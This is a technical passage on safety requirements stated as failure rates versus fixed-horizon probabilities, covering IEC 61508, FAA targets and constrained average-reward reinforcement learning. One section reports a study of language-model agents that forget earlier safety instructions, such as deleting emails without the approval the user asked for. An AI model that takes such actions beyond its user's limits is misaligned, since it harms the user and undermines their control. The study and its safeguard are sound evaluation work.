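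Slow mixing makes the reward rate hard to measure. Suppose breakdowns under fast running and repairs both become 100 times less likely per step. The reward rate of "always fast" is still 6/7, but the machine now works for an average of 200 steps at a time and then stays broken for an average of 500. After 10,000 steps, the typical error of the average reward is about 0.23, compared with 0.018 for the original machine. The two policies' reward rates differ by only 0.14, so even a run of that length can easily give the wrong ranking. Discounted methods are also affected. Adamczyk and colleagues note that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ must exceed the mixing time for a discounted solution to approximate the average-reward one, and that the mixing time is hard to estimate even when the transition probabilities are known.

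Few benchmarks test what the average-reward objective is supposed to measure. Hisaki and Ono's experiments reset robots after 1,000 steps even if they never fall, in both training and evaluation. These resets help the learner by returning it to familiar states and giving it new chances to explore. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* examines why SAC performs poorly without them and looks for ways to recover the lost performance without training a separate policy to reset the robot.

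Benchmarks for agents that keep learning as their tasks change have similar limits. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) finds that several suites retain episodic resets, and that even some reset-free testbeds allow occasional outside resets. One multi-objective benchmark, built on navigation tasks and on Hopper and Ant, also signals task changes to the agent and does not test long-horizon performance or risk.

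Short evaluations are a particular problem for safety. Adamczyk and colleagues score each policy by its average return over ten episodes. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the evaluation has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 steps on average.

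## Safety requirements stated as rates and as fixed-horizon probabilities

A safety requirement can limit how often a system fails, for example to one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Alternatively, it can set a minimum probability that the system runs for a given time without failing, such as a 99.9% chance of no failure within a year. If $\lambda$ is the *failure rate*, the long-run average number of failures per hour, the two forms are

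$$\lambda \le \lambda_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(\text{no failure within } T \text{ hours}) \ge 1-\delta$$

A limit on the failure rate is a condition on a long-run average, while a limit on the probability is a fixed-horizon condition.

### Targets in safety standards

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The type of target depends on how often the function has to act. PR electronics, a manufacturer of signal-processing devices, puts the dividing line at one demand per year. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* describes a protection system on a chemical plant that acts only when something else has failed. It also describes burner control in a furnace, which works continuously, so its own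 failure causes a hazard unless another safeguard intervenes.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Chance of a dangerous failure within a year at the upper hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 0.009% |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.09% |
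| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.9% |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 8.4% |

The last column, which isn't part of the standard, converts each hourly limit into a fixed-horizon probability, assuming the risk is the same in every hour.

Aviation authorities also use hourly figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large airliners, sets a target probability for each failure condition according to its severity. A catastrophic condition, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people, should have an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. The target is $10^{-7}$ for hazardous conditions and $10^{-5}$ for major ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

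The FAA defines its strictest category, "extremely improbable", both as a rate and over a fixed horizon. Numerically, it means a rate of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. In words, it means a condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The two definitions are roughly consistent for a fleet of moderate size. If 1,000 airliners fly 60,000 hours each, a condition with a rate of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour has about a 6% chance of ever occurring.

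### Failure rates as average rewards

An average reward can express a failure rate if the agent receives a cost of 1 on each step with a failure and 0 on all other steps. The long-run average of this cost is the number of failures per step. Under "always fast", the machine works 2/7 of the time and breaks with probability 0.5 on each working step, so its failure rate is 1/7.

The *renewal-reward theorem* gives the same result without the stationary distribution. It applies to any process that repeatedly starts afresh, so that its history divides into independent cycles with the same probabilities. If the expected cycle length is finite, then

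$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{expected failures per cycle}}{\text{expected cycle length}}$$

The proof uses the law of large numbers. After $n$ cycles, the number of failures per step is the total number of failures divided by the total length. Dividing both totals by $n$ gives averages over cycles, which converge to the expected number of failures in a cycle and the expected cycle length. The unfinished cycle at the end makes no difference in the limit. Within a cycle, the length and the number of failures may depend on each other in any way. For the machine, a cycle runs from one repair to the next. It contains one breakdown and lasts 7 steps on average, which again gives a rate of 1/7.

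The FAA's method has the same structure, with flights as the cycles. It treats an aircraft's life as a series of average flights, estimates the probability of the failure condition per flight and divides by the average flight time. A probability of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on a five-hour flight therefore meets the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. When a hidden fault can persist from one flight to the next until an inspection finds it, the risk can differ between flights, and the method averages the probability over all the flights in the period.

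The low-demand targets in IEC 61508 are also long-run averages, but of the fraction of time a safety function is out of order rather than how often it fails. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop on the standard, gives the example of an emergency shut-off valve that develops 2.1 dangerous hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year. On average, a fault begins midway between tests, so it lasts 4,380 hours plus 120 hours for the repair. The valve is therefore out of order about $2.1 \times 10^{-6} \times 4500 = 0.0095$ of the time, which is also the probability that it fails when an emergency arises at a random moment.

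The distinction between failure rate and time spent broken matters when a designer chooses the cost function. Under "always fast", the machine has a failure rate of 1/7 but is broken 5/7 of the time. Faster repairs would reduce the time it spends broken but raise the failure rate, because the machine would return to work sooner and break again.

### Why engineers use rates

A rate doesn't depend on an arbitrary horizon. Many systems have no planned end, but a requirement for one year of safe operation doesn't cover the second year. A designer could skip maintenance that prevents failures only after month 12 and still meet the requirement. A limit on the long-run rate avoids this end effect.

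Rates are also easy to add, because the expected number of failures from several hazards is the sum of the expected numbers from each, even if the hazards depend on one another. Adding fixed-horizon probabilities gives only an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure. If two hazards each have a 1% chance of causing a failure this year, the chance of at least one failure is 2% if the two failures never occur together, 1.99% if they are independent and 1% if they always occur together.

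Engineers rely on additivity to divide a target between components. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, part of a safety guide, tells users to add the hourly failure rates of the chain of devices that perform a function, then compare the total with the limit in the standard. The 61508 Association also adds low-demand probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. In its example, the pressure sensors contribute 0.000236, the control electronics 0.000002 and a pair of shut-off valves 0.00105. The total of 0.00129 falls within SIL 2, and most of it comes from the valves.

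The aviation figure of $10^{-9}$ also comes from dividing a total. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. It concluded that all systems together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Because checking this total directly would have required analyzing every hazard at once, the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

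In the fleet of 1,000 airliners, any one condition is unlikely ever to occur, but if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime would be six. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that combining these targets with fail-safe design has kept safety acceptable in service.

Another advantage of rates is that operating records usually contain the data needed to calculate them, which are the number of failures and the hours of use. An operator can divide failures by hours at any time, but may have no record of separate fixed-length missions. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics may count accidents per million flights, departures or flight hours, and prefers hours because they measure how long people are exposed to the risk.

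### Converting between the two forms

A conversion requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest is a *constant hazard*, which means that a system that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every hour, whatever its age or condition. Then

$$\Pr(\text{no failure within } T) = e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\ln \Pr(\text{no failure within } T)}{T}$$

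A 0.999 chance of no failure in 8,760 hours, which is one year, corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.999}{8760} \approx 1.14 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

In the other direction, the same rate gives a probability for any length of time:

| Operating time | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.999 |
| 10 years | 0.990 |
| 100 years | 0.905 |
| 1,000 years | 0.368 |

These figures also apply to fleets whose members fail independently. A hundred machines running for one year accumulate 100 machine-years, so there is a 9.5% chance that at least one fails.

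Failure rates often vary in practice because new components may have manufacturing defects and old ones wear out. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to use the constant failure rate of a mature component, after early defects have shown up and before wear begins. When a component's failure rate changes during the aircraft's life, reliability analysis can determine when to replace the component.

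The machine under "always fast" shows how far the conversion can be wrong. Its long-run failure rate is 1/7 per step, whether it starts out working or broken. A constant hazard of 1/7 would give a 0.463 probability of no breakdown in five steps. The true probability is 0.031 if the machine starts out working. It is 0.525 if the machine starts out broken, because it can't break down again until it is repaired.

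One conversion works without a constant hazard. Suppose that from *every* state, including the one just after a failure, the chance of a failure in the next $T$ hours is at most $\delta$. After one failure, less than $T$ hours of the window remain, so the chance of another failure in the same window is again at most $\delta$. The probability of at least $k$ failures is then at most $\delta^k$, and adding these limits for all $k$ gives an expected number of at most $\delta/(1-\delta)$. Hence

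$$\lambda \le \frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)\,T}$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 8760$, the limit is again about $1.14 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A fixed-horizon requirement that applies from every state therefore implies a limit on the rate, but a low rate does not guarantee a low risk from every state.

### What a rate guarantees over a finite deployment

A rate limit still says something about a finite deployment, provided that the span of the corresponding differential values is known. Apply the exact formula for total reward over $T$ steps to the failure cost. Let $f$ be the failure rate per step, and let $h_c$ be the differential values of the failure cost, which measure how many more failures to expect from each state than the rate alone predicts. If $N_T$ is the number of failures in $T$ steps, then

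$$\mathbb{E}[N_T] = fT + h_c(s) - \mathbb{E}[h_c(S_T)] \le fT + \mathrm{span}(h_c)$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. A run with at least one failure adds 1 or more to the count, so the probability of such a run can't exceed the expected count:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure in } T \text{ steps}) \le fT + \mathrm{span}(h_c)$$

This holds from any starting state and doesn't require a constant hazard or independent failures, but it assumes that the policy has the same failure rate from every state.

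For the machine under "always fast", the evaluation equation of the broken state is $0.2\,\Delta = f$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two values, so $f = 1/7$ gives a span of 5/7. A broken machine is less exposed to breakdowns than a working one because it can't break down while it is under repair. For one step, the bound is 6/7, while the true probability from a working start is 0.5. The bound reaches 1 after two steps and is useless from then on.

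The bound is much tighter when failures are rare. Suppose running the machine fast breaks it with probability one in a million per step instead of 0.5. The failure rate is then almost exactly one in a million, and the span is five in a million. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 0.001005, while the true probability is 0.0009995 if the machine starts out working.

If the starting state $s$ is known, replacing the span with $h_c(s) - \min h_c$ gives a tighter bound. This term is zero for a run that starts in the safest state, where $h_c$ is lowest, so the expected number of failures is at most $fT$.

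Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, derived a bound of the same shape for systems that a neural network controls. They look for a *barrier certificate*, a function $B$ that assigns a non-negative number to every state, is at least some level $\ell$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. If such a function exists, then

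$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{B(s_0) + cT}{\ell}$$

The failure-cost values give one such function, which is the number of failures so far plus $h_c(S_t) - \min h_c$. This sum is never negative, is at least 1 once a failure has occurred, and rises by exactly $f$ per step on average. With $\ell = 1$, the certificate gives the same bound as the calculation from a known starting state. But the certificate only has to satisfy inequalities, so it doesn't require the exact values, and it works with continuous states. Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as $B$ and then check that it satisfies the conditions everywhere.

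Linear bounds such as these eventually exceed 1, so Zhi and colleagues also proved versions that change exponentially with $T$ and may be tighter. They tested the approach on four standard control problems with random sensor errors, including balancing a pole on a cart. Their method first tries to prove that the system is never unsafe, then looks for a lower bound on the probability that it stays safe forever, and turns to finite horizons if that bound is too low to be useful. They found no failures when they simulated the systems that the first step had certified.

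### What a rate leaves out

The time span a requirement covers can matter more than the rate. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of failing while technicians set it up, and afterwards fails once per ten million hours. The setup period doesn't affect the long-run rate, which is below a limit of $1.14 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. But the chance of a failure in the first year is nearly 1.1%, about eleven times the 0.1% obtained by converting that limit under a constant hazard. Normal operation takes about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to add as many expected failures as the setup. The machine that runs fast for its first million steps and carefully from then on is a more extreme case, since its long-run failure rate is 0.

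A rate also doesn't show whether failures cluster. Suppose one plant has a single failure every 1,000 hours on average, at random times, and another has a burst of 100 failures every 100,000 hours on average. Both have the same failure rate, but the chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is 37% at the first plant and 99% at the second. Clustering therefore helps if any failure would ruin the job, but it does harm if the plant can cope with isolated failures and not with many at once, for instance because it has two spare pumps.

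A system with a low average risk can also have short periods of high risk. Suppose an aircraft has a hidden fault 0.1% of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe while the fault is present is $10^{-6}$ per flight hour. The average meets the target of $10^{-9}$, but passengers on a flight with the fault face 1,000 times that risk. The FAA has extra criteria for catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. These criteria limit how long the hidden fault may last and how much risk remains while it is present.

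Averaging over a long flight can also make a risk look smaller. A $5 \times 10^{-9}$ chance of catastrophe at take-off becomes $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour on a ten-hour flight. In some cases, the FAA therefore divides the probability per flight by one hour instead of the average flight time.

For a mission of known length, a fixed-horizon probability is a better measure than a long-run rate. Suppose an engineer must choose a part for a 1,000-hour mission. One part has a constant hazard of one failure per 100,000 hours, so it has about a 1% chance of failing during the mission. Another never fails in its first 2,000 hours but wears out after 20,000 hours on average. With immediate replacement after each failure, the second part has five times the long-run failure rate of the first. A new part of the second type is still the right choice, because it can't fail before the mission ends.

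### Learning with a fixed-horizon limit

Fixed-horizon requirements are harder to learn from data, particularly over long horizons. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has to maximise its total reward while staying safe for an entire run. A policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe if

$$\Pr(S_t \text{ is safe for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T) \ge 1-\delta$$

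Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost of a run, for example the expected number of unsafe steps. Chen and Paternain object that such a limit can allow every run to be unsafe. For example, if the limit is 10 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, a policy that is unsafe for 5 steps in each run satisfies the limit.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ removes this problem, because by Markov's inequality the probability of any unsafe step is then also at most $\delta$. But this limit can be much too strict. If 0.5% of runs have 100 unsafe steps each and the rest have none, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. The policy is safe in 99.5% of runs, but it exceeds a limit of 0.01 by a factor of 50. A bound on the expected number of failures has the same weakness when failures cluster.

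Optimising the probability directly avoids this strictness but makes learning noisy. The agent receives one safety signal for the whole run, safe or unsafe, and has to work out which of its many actions were responsible. Its estimates of how to improve the policy are correct on average but have a high variance that grows with the horizon. Safety signals on individual steps reduce the variance, but the agent then solves a stricter problem.

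Chen and Paternain's compromise gives the agent a safety bonus on a step only if all $N+1$ steps in the window ending there were safe. With $N = 0$ the method counts safe steps individually, and with $N = T$ it requires the whole run to be safe. They proved that a policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe whenever the expected number of fully safe windows is at least $T+1-N-\delta$. The proof sums each window's probability of containing an unsafe step.

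A larger $N$ doesn't always make this condition less strict. A single unsafe step in the middle of a long run spoils 11 windows when $N = 10$, but only one when $N$ is 0 or $T$, so an intermediate window can make the condition stricter than either extreme. The algorithm partly avoids this problem because it adjusts the bonus without using the threshold, raising it when too few complete runs are safe and lowering it when more are safe than necessary. Chen and Paternain tested the algorithm on a simulated ball and car, each with three tasks: running between two boundaries, driving in a circle and reaching targets among obstacles. They report that intermediate windows balanced reward and safety better than either extreme.

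Control engineers face a related problem when they check safety only a moment ahead. A controller that stays safe with probability 0.9999 on each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that calculates the chance of staying safe over a long period ahead and, at each moment, restricts the controls so that this chance doesn't fall below a target. Calculating the probability takes a lot of computation, but this can be done in advance, so only the immediate change in the probability has to be checked in real time.

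### Hazards in long-running AI agents

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the risk of a failure accumulates in AI agents built on language models. The failure is that an agent forgets a safety instruction from much earlier in a conversation. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue the clean-up, and it deletes emails without approval.

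Shen and colleagues' test has 103 scenarios, each in four versions. The conversation before the task is either short or long, and the final request either repeats the safety instruction or doesn't. Nobody tries to trick the agent. With a long conversation and no reminder, GPT-5.5 completed the task in an unsafe way in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three versions. A failure counts as forgetting only if the agent completed the same task safely when reminded. By this stricter measure, GPT-5.5's rate was 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4% to 17.1%. The other four large models tested had rates between 6.8% and 9.1%.

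The paper also proves a general result about repeated risks. Let $\epsilon_k$ be a lower limit on the chance of a violation at the $k$-th opportunity, given that none has happened before. If the sum of these limits is infinite, a violation eventually happens with probability 1. If every $\epsilon_k$ is at least some fixed $\epsilon$, then

$$\Pr(\text{violation within } n \text{ opportunities}) \ge 1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

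If each resumed task carried a 12.4% risk, ten of them would give a 73% chance of at least one violation. This is only an illustration. The scenarios are designed to make forgetting likely, so everyday tasks may carry less risk.

The result complements the bound from the failure rate, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a failure. It also shows that a failure rate of 0 doesn't mean that failures never happen. Suppose the chance of a violation at opportunity $k$ is $1/(k+1)$, whatever happened earlier. The chance of no violation in the first $n$ opportunities is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to 0, so a violation is eventually certain. Yet the average number of violations per opportunity also goes to 0, because the expected total grows only like the logarithm of $n$. If the chance is $1/(k+1)^2$ instead, the expected total is finite and half of all runs never have a violation. The distinction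 matters most for failures that cannot be undone, because a single violation is enough to cause permanent harm.

### Evidence for very low rates

It is much easier to state a low failure rate than to demonstrate one. With a constant hazard, a system with failure rate $\lambda$ has a probability of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of running for $n$ hours without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a test must be long enough that a system with that rate would get through it without failing only 5% of the time. This requires

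$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on a single machine |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A thousand machines could complete the test for a rate of one failure per ten million hours in about three and a half years. If one of them failed during that time, the total required testing time would rise to about 47 million hours.

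Stating the requirement as a fixed-horizon probability doesn't shorten the test. Demonstrating a 0.999 chance of surviving a year takes about 3,000 failure-free machine-years, or 26 million hours. The rate test assumes a constant hazard, so every hour of operation counts equally and 30 million new machines could each run for one hour, but that would miss failures caused by wear. A test of complete one-year runs makes no assumption about how the hazard changes during the year, but it can't use shorter runs as easily.

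A test without failures is weaker evidence of safety when failures cluster. Suppose failures come in bursts of 100 and the overall rate is exactly one failure per ten million hours. Bursts then occur once per billion hours on average, so the system has a 97% chance of passing the 30-million-hour test even though its rate is not below the limit. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

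For this reason, engineers rarely demonstrate the lowest rates by testing a complete system. They test components, whose failure rates are higher, and combine the results. If two independent channels each have a $10^{-5}$ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is $10^{-10}$. Each channel needs only about 300,000 hours of testing. However, the calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures disable both channels at once, the chance that both fail rises to about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher.

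The shut-off valves in the 61508 Association's example show the same effect. The plant has two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The Association assumed that 10% of valve failures affect both, and these shared failures account for about 90% of the probability that neither valve closes. When it also allowed for tests that miss some faults and for more shared failures among the sensors and their input modules, the failure probability of the whole safety function rose from 0.00129 to 0.00339.

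The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable. Manufacturers should also justify their assumptions and data, and check whether failures they treat as independent could have a common cause. Even a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ is insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Small tests of AI agents provide far weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that repeats relevant instructions to the agent and checks each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 long-conversation runs, five for each of 103 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the violation rate would be below about 0.6% per task with 95% confidence. However, repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once raises the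 limit to about 2.9%.

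## Learning under a limit on long-run cost

On the machine described so far, "always careful" has the highest reward rate and never causes a breakdown, so maximising reward is also safe. Suppose the reward for a fast step rises from 3 to 4. "Always fast" then averages 8/7 per step, more than the 1 per step of "always careful", and its failure rate is still 1/7. An agent that maximises only its reward rate will now run the machine fast. A safety limit, such as an hourly failure rate from an engineering standard, therefore has to be specified separately from the reward.

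A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each state and action a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The agent's task is to

$$\text{maximise } g_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_\pi \le \ell$$

where $\bar c_\pi$ is the long-run average cost per step and $\ell$ is the limit. For the machine, let the cost be the expected number of breakdowns, which is 0.5 for a fast step and 0 otherwise, and let the limit be 0.05 breakdowns per step. Other long-run averages fit the same form. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mention a telecommunications network that carries as much traffic as possible while keeping the average delay low. Some papers set a lower limit on a benefit instead of an upper limit on a cost, which is the same problem with the sign changed.

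### The linear program and the randomised policy

The *occupancy measure* $x(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Both the reward rate and the cost rate are weighted sums of these shares. In a unichain process with known transition probabilities, the constrained problem is therefore a linear program:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le \ell,$$

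$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a) \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x \ge 0$$

The equations in the second line require the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it, as for the stationary distribution. The solution also gives the policy, under which the agent takes action $a$ in each state $s$ it visits with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

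For the machine, let $x_f$ be the share of time spent running fast. The flow equation is $0.5\,x_f = 0.2\,x(\text{broken})$, so the machine is broken for a share $2.5\,x_f$ of the time, and careful running takes up the remaining $1 - 3.5\,x_f$. The reward rate is then $(1 - 3.5\,x_f) + 4\,x_f = 1 + 0.5\,x_f$. The limit requires $0.5\,x_f \le 0.05$, so the best choice is $x_f = 0.1$:

| Policy | Share careful | Share fast | Share broken | Reward rate | Breakdowns per step |
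|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0 | 2/7 | 5/7 | 8/7 | 1/7 |
| Best within the limit | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The machine works 75% of the time under the best policy, so the agent runs a working machine fast with probability 0.1/0.75, or 2/15. Neither deterministic policy does as well, because "always fast" exceeds the limit and "always careful" uses none of the permitted breakdowns.

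A single cost limit requires little randomness. With $S$ states, the equations amount to $S$ independent conditions, and the cost limit adds one more. The linear program therefore has an optimal solution with at most $S+1$ positive entries, so at most one of the visited states needs a random choice between two actions. A counter can replace this randomness. An agent that runs fast on 2 of every 15 working steps has the same long-run rates, but its action depends on both the count and the machine's state.

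Ordinary policy iteration doesn't find this policy, because it picks the highest-value action in each state separately. The limit applies to the whole run, so whether a fast step is acceptable in one state depends on how much cost the agent incurs in the other states.

### The price of the limit

The *Lagrangian* form replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = g_\pi - \lambda\left(\bar c_\pi - \ell\right)$$

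For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, this is an ordinary average-reward problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. The difficulty is finding the right $\lambda$. *Strong duality* holds if the lowest value of $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all multipliers equals the best reward rate achievable within the cost limit.

For the machine, the right penalty is 1 per breakdown. A fast step earns 3 more than a careful one, but it causes 0.5 breakdowns on average, and each breakdown loses 5 steps of careful running. The net gain is $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ per fast step, or 1 per breakdown. If the owner tightens the limit from 0.05 to 0.04, the reward rate falls by 0.01. An owner who thinks a breakdown does more than 1 unit of additional harm should therefore ask for a stricter limit.

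Penalizing cost isn't enough to produce the best policy. When the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, "always fast" earns the most, and when it is above 1, "always careful" does. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two earns the same, including mixtures that break the limit. Methods that learn by adjusting the penalty therefore tend to swing between policies that are too risky and policies that are too cautious. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) lists weak constraint satisfaction and unstable oscillation as common problems of Lagrangian and penalty methods.

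### When the best rate is out of reach

In a weakly communicating process, the constrained problem may have no optimal stationary policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* gives an example that fits the two-room robot. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the workshop and must spend at least half its steps standing at a charger in the other room. Steps spent crossing between the rooms earn nothing and don't count as charging.

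The robot has to keep crossing between the charger and the workshop to both charge and work, but each crossing wastes a step. If it leaves the charger with probability 0.01 per step and the workshop with probability 0.0102, it spends half its time charging and earns 0.4899 per step. Lower probabilities bring the reward rate closer to 0.5, but at probability 0 the robot never crosses, so no stationary policy reaches 0.5. A policy that stays longer in each room on each visit does reach 0.5.

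This difficulty arises because stationary policies can't achieve every occupancy measure in the region that the linear program describes. Unconstrained problems don't have it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proves that stationary policies miss only some points on the boundary of the region and achieve all of its corners. The linear program therefore still gives the right optimal rate, even if no stationary policy attains it, and strong duality holds. It is unclear whether duality holds for stationary policies in multichain processes.

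### Measuring a learner

Most of the theory scores a learner by two totals after $T$ steps:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (g^* - R_t), \qquad \text{violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - \ell)$$

Here $g^*$ is the best reward rate within the cost limit and $c_t$ is the cost on step $t$. If both totals grow more slowly than $T$, the long-run average reward is at least $g^*$ and the long-run average cost is at most the limit.

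Good and bad periods can cancel in both totals. Suppose an agent runs the machine fast for 1,000 steps, causing about 143 breakdowns when the limit allows 50, and then runs it carefully for 1,857 steps. The violation and the regret both end at about zero, because the careful period offsets the excess breakdowns and the agent earned 93 more than the benchmark in the fast period and 93 less in the careful one. The agent has exchanged violation for reward at the price of 1. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proves more generally that, apart from random variation, an agent can beat the benchmark only by exceeding the limit, and gains at most the price for each unit of violation.

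### Primal-dual learning

A *primal-dual* learner updates its policy and the price together. The policy maximises reward minus priced cost, while the price rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c_t - \ell)\right)$$

If the penalty per breakdown starts at zero, it equals $\eta$ times the total violation so far, at least until it first returns to zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, the machine must have 100 more breakdowns than the limit allows before the penalty reaches 1 and the agent has any reason to be careful. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the penalty swing more widely later.

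*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm...* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) introduced Triple-QA, a method of this kind that stores no transition probabilities. It keeps one table of action values for the reward and another for the constrained quantity, and chooses the action with the best weighted sum of the two values. It changes the weight on the constrained quantity only once every $T^{2/3}$ steps, so that the tables have time to adjust. It also uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one, and this margin eventually offsets the early violations.

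The regret of Triple-QA grows at most like $T^{5/6}$, and its expected violation is zero or less once $T$ is large enough. The proof assumes that every policy visits every state, which is false for the machine, and that some policy satisfies the limit with a positive margin, called the slack. The slack is 0.05 for the machine because "always careful" has no breakdowns. For two states, two actions and this slack, the theorem requires $T$ to be more than $10^{25}$. Triple-QA also uses a discount factor of $1 - T^{-1/6}$, which is 0.9 for a run of a million steps and so below the critical value of 20/21 for the original machine.

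Triple-QA did better in simulation than its theorem suggests. Wei and colleagues tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where an agent heads for a goal, moves at random 3% of the time and incurs a cost of 1 for hitting an obstacle. The cost limit was 0.15 per step. Over five trials, Triple-QA quickly learned to earn a high reward within the limit, while a Q-learning method without constraints earned more but exceeded the limit.

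Other learners estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. For processes in which every policy visits every state, Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, reduced the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ and the violation to a constant. They also gave the first algorithms with guarantees for weakly communicating processes. One divides the run into blocks and plans each as a finite-horizon problem. Its regret and violation grow like $T^{2/3}$. Adding limits on the span of the differential values reduces both to order $\sqrt{T}$, but it makes the planning problem non-convex, and there is no known efficient way to solve it.

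Provodin and colleagues use *posterior sampling*. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a set of transition probabilities at random from its current beliefs, solves the linear program for them and follows the resulting policy. If no policy satisfies the limit under the sampled probabilities, the agent heads for the state it has visited least. An earlier method ignored the limit in that case and relied on the agent to visit every state anyway, which it might never do in a communicating process. The new algorithm doesn't need to know the length of the run or the span. Its regret and violation are at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, where $D$ is the diameter, and a known lower bound is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. The upper bound is an average over the problems that the agent initially considers possible, so it doesn't cover the worst case.

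The algorithm in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* is primal-dual and works with features of states and actions instead of a table. It plans a run of a million steps as 10,000 blocks of 100 steps each. After each block, it updates the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, which it keeps at or below 2 divided by the slack. It also uses the known spans of an optimal policy to cap the differences between states' estimated values. This cap reduces the regret and constraint violation from order $T^{3/4}$ in earlier work to order $T^{2/3}$. They remain above order $\sqrt{T}$ because each change in the multiplier changes the agent's reward function, so its value estimates have to change too.

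### Recording the violation in the state

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, closed this gap for problems small enough for a table. They removed the changing price and made the violation so far, $z$, part of the state. The agent's reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

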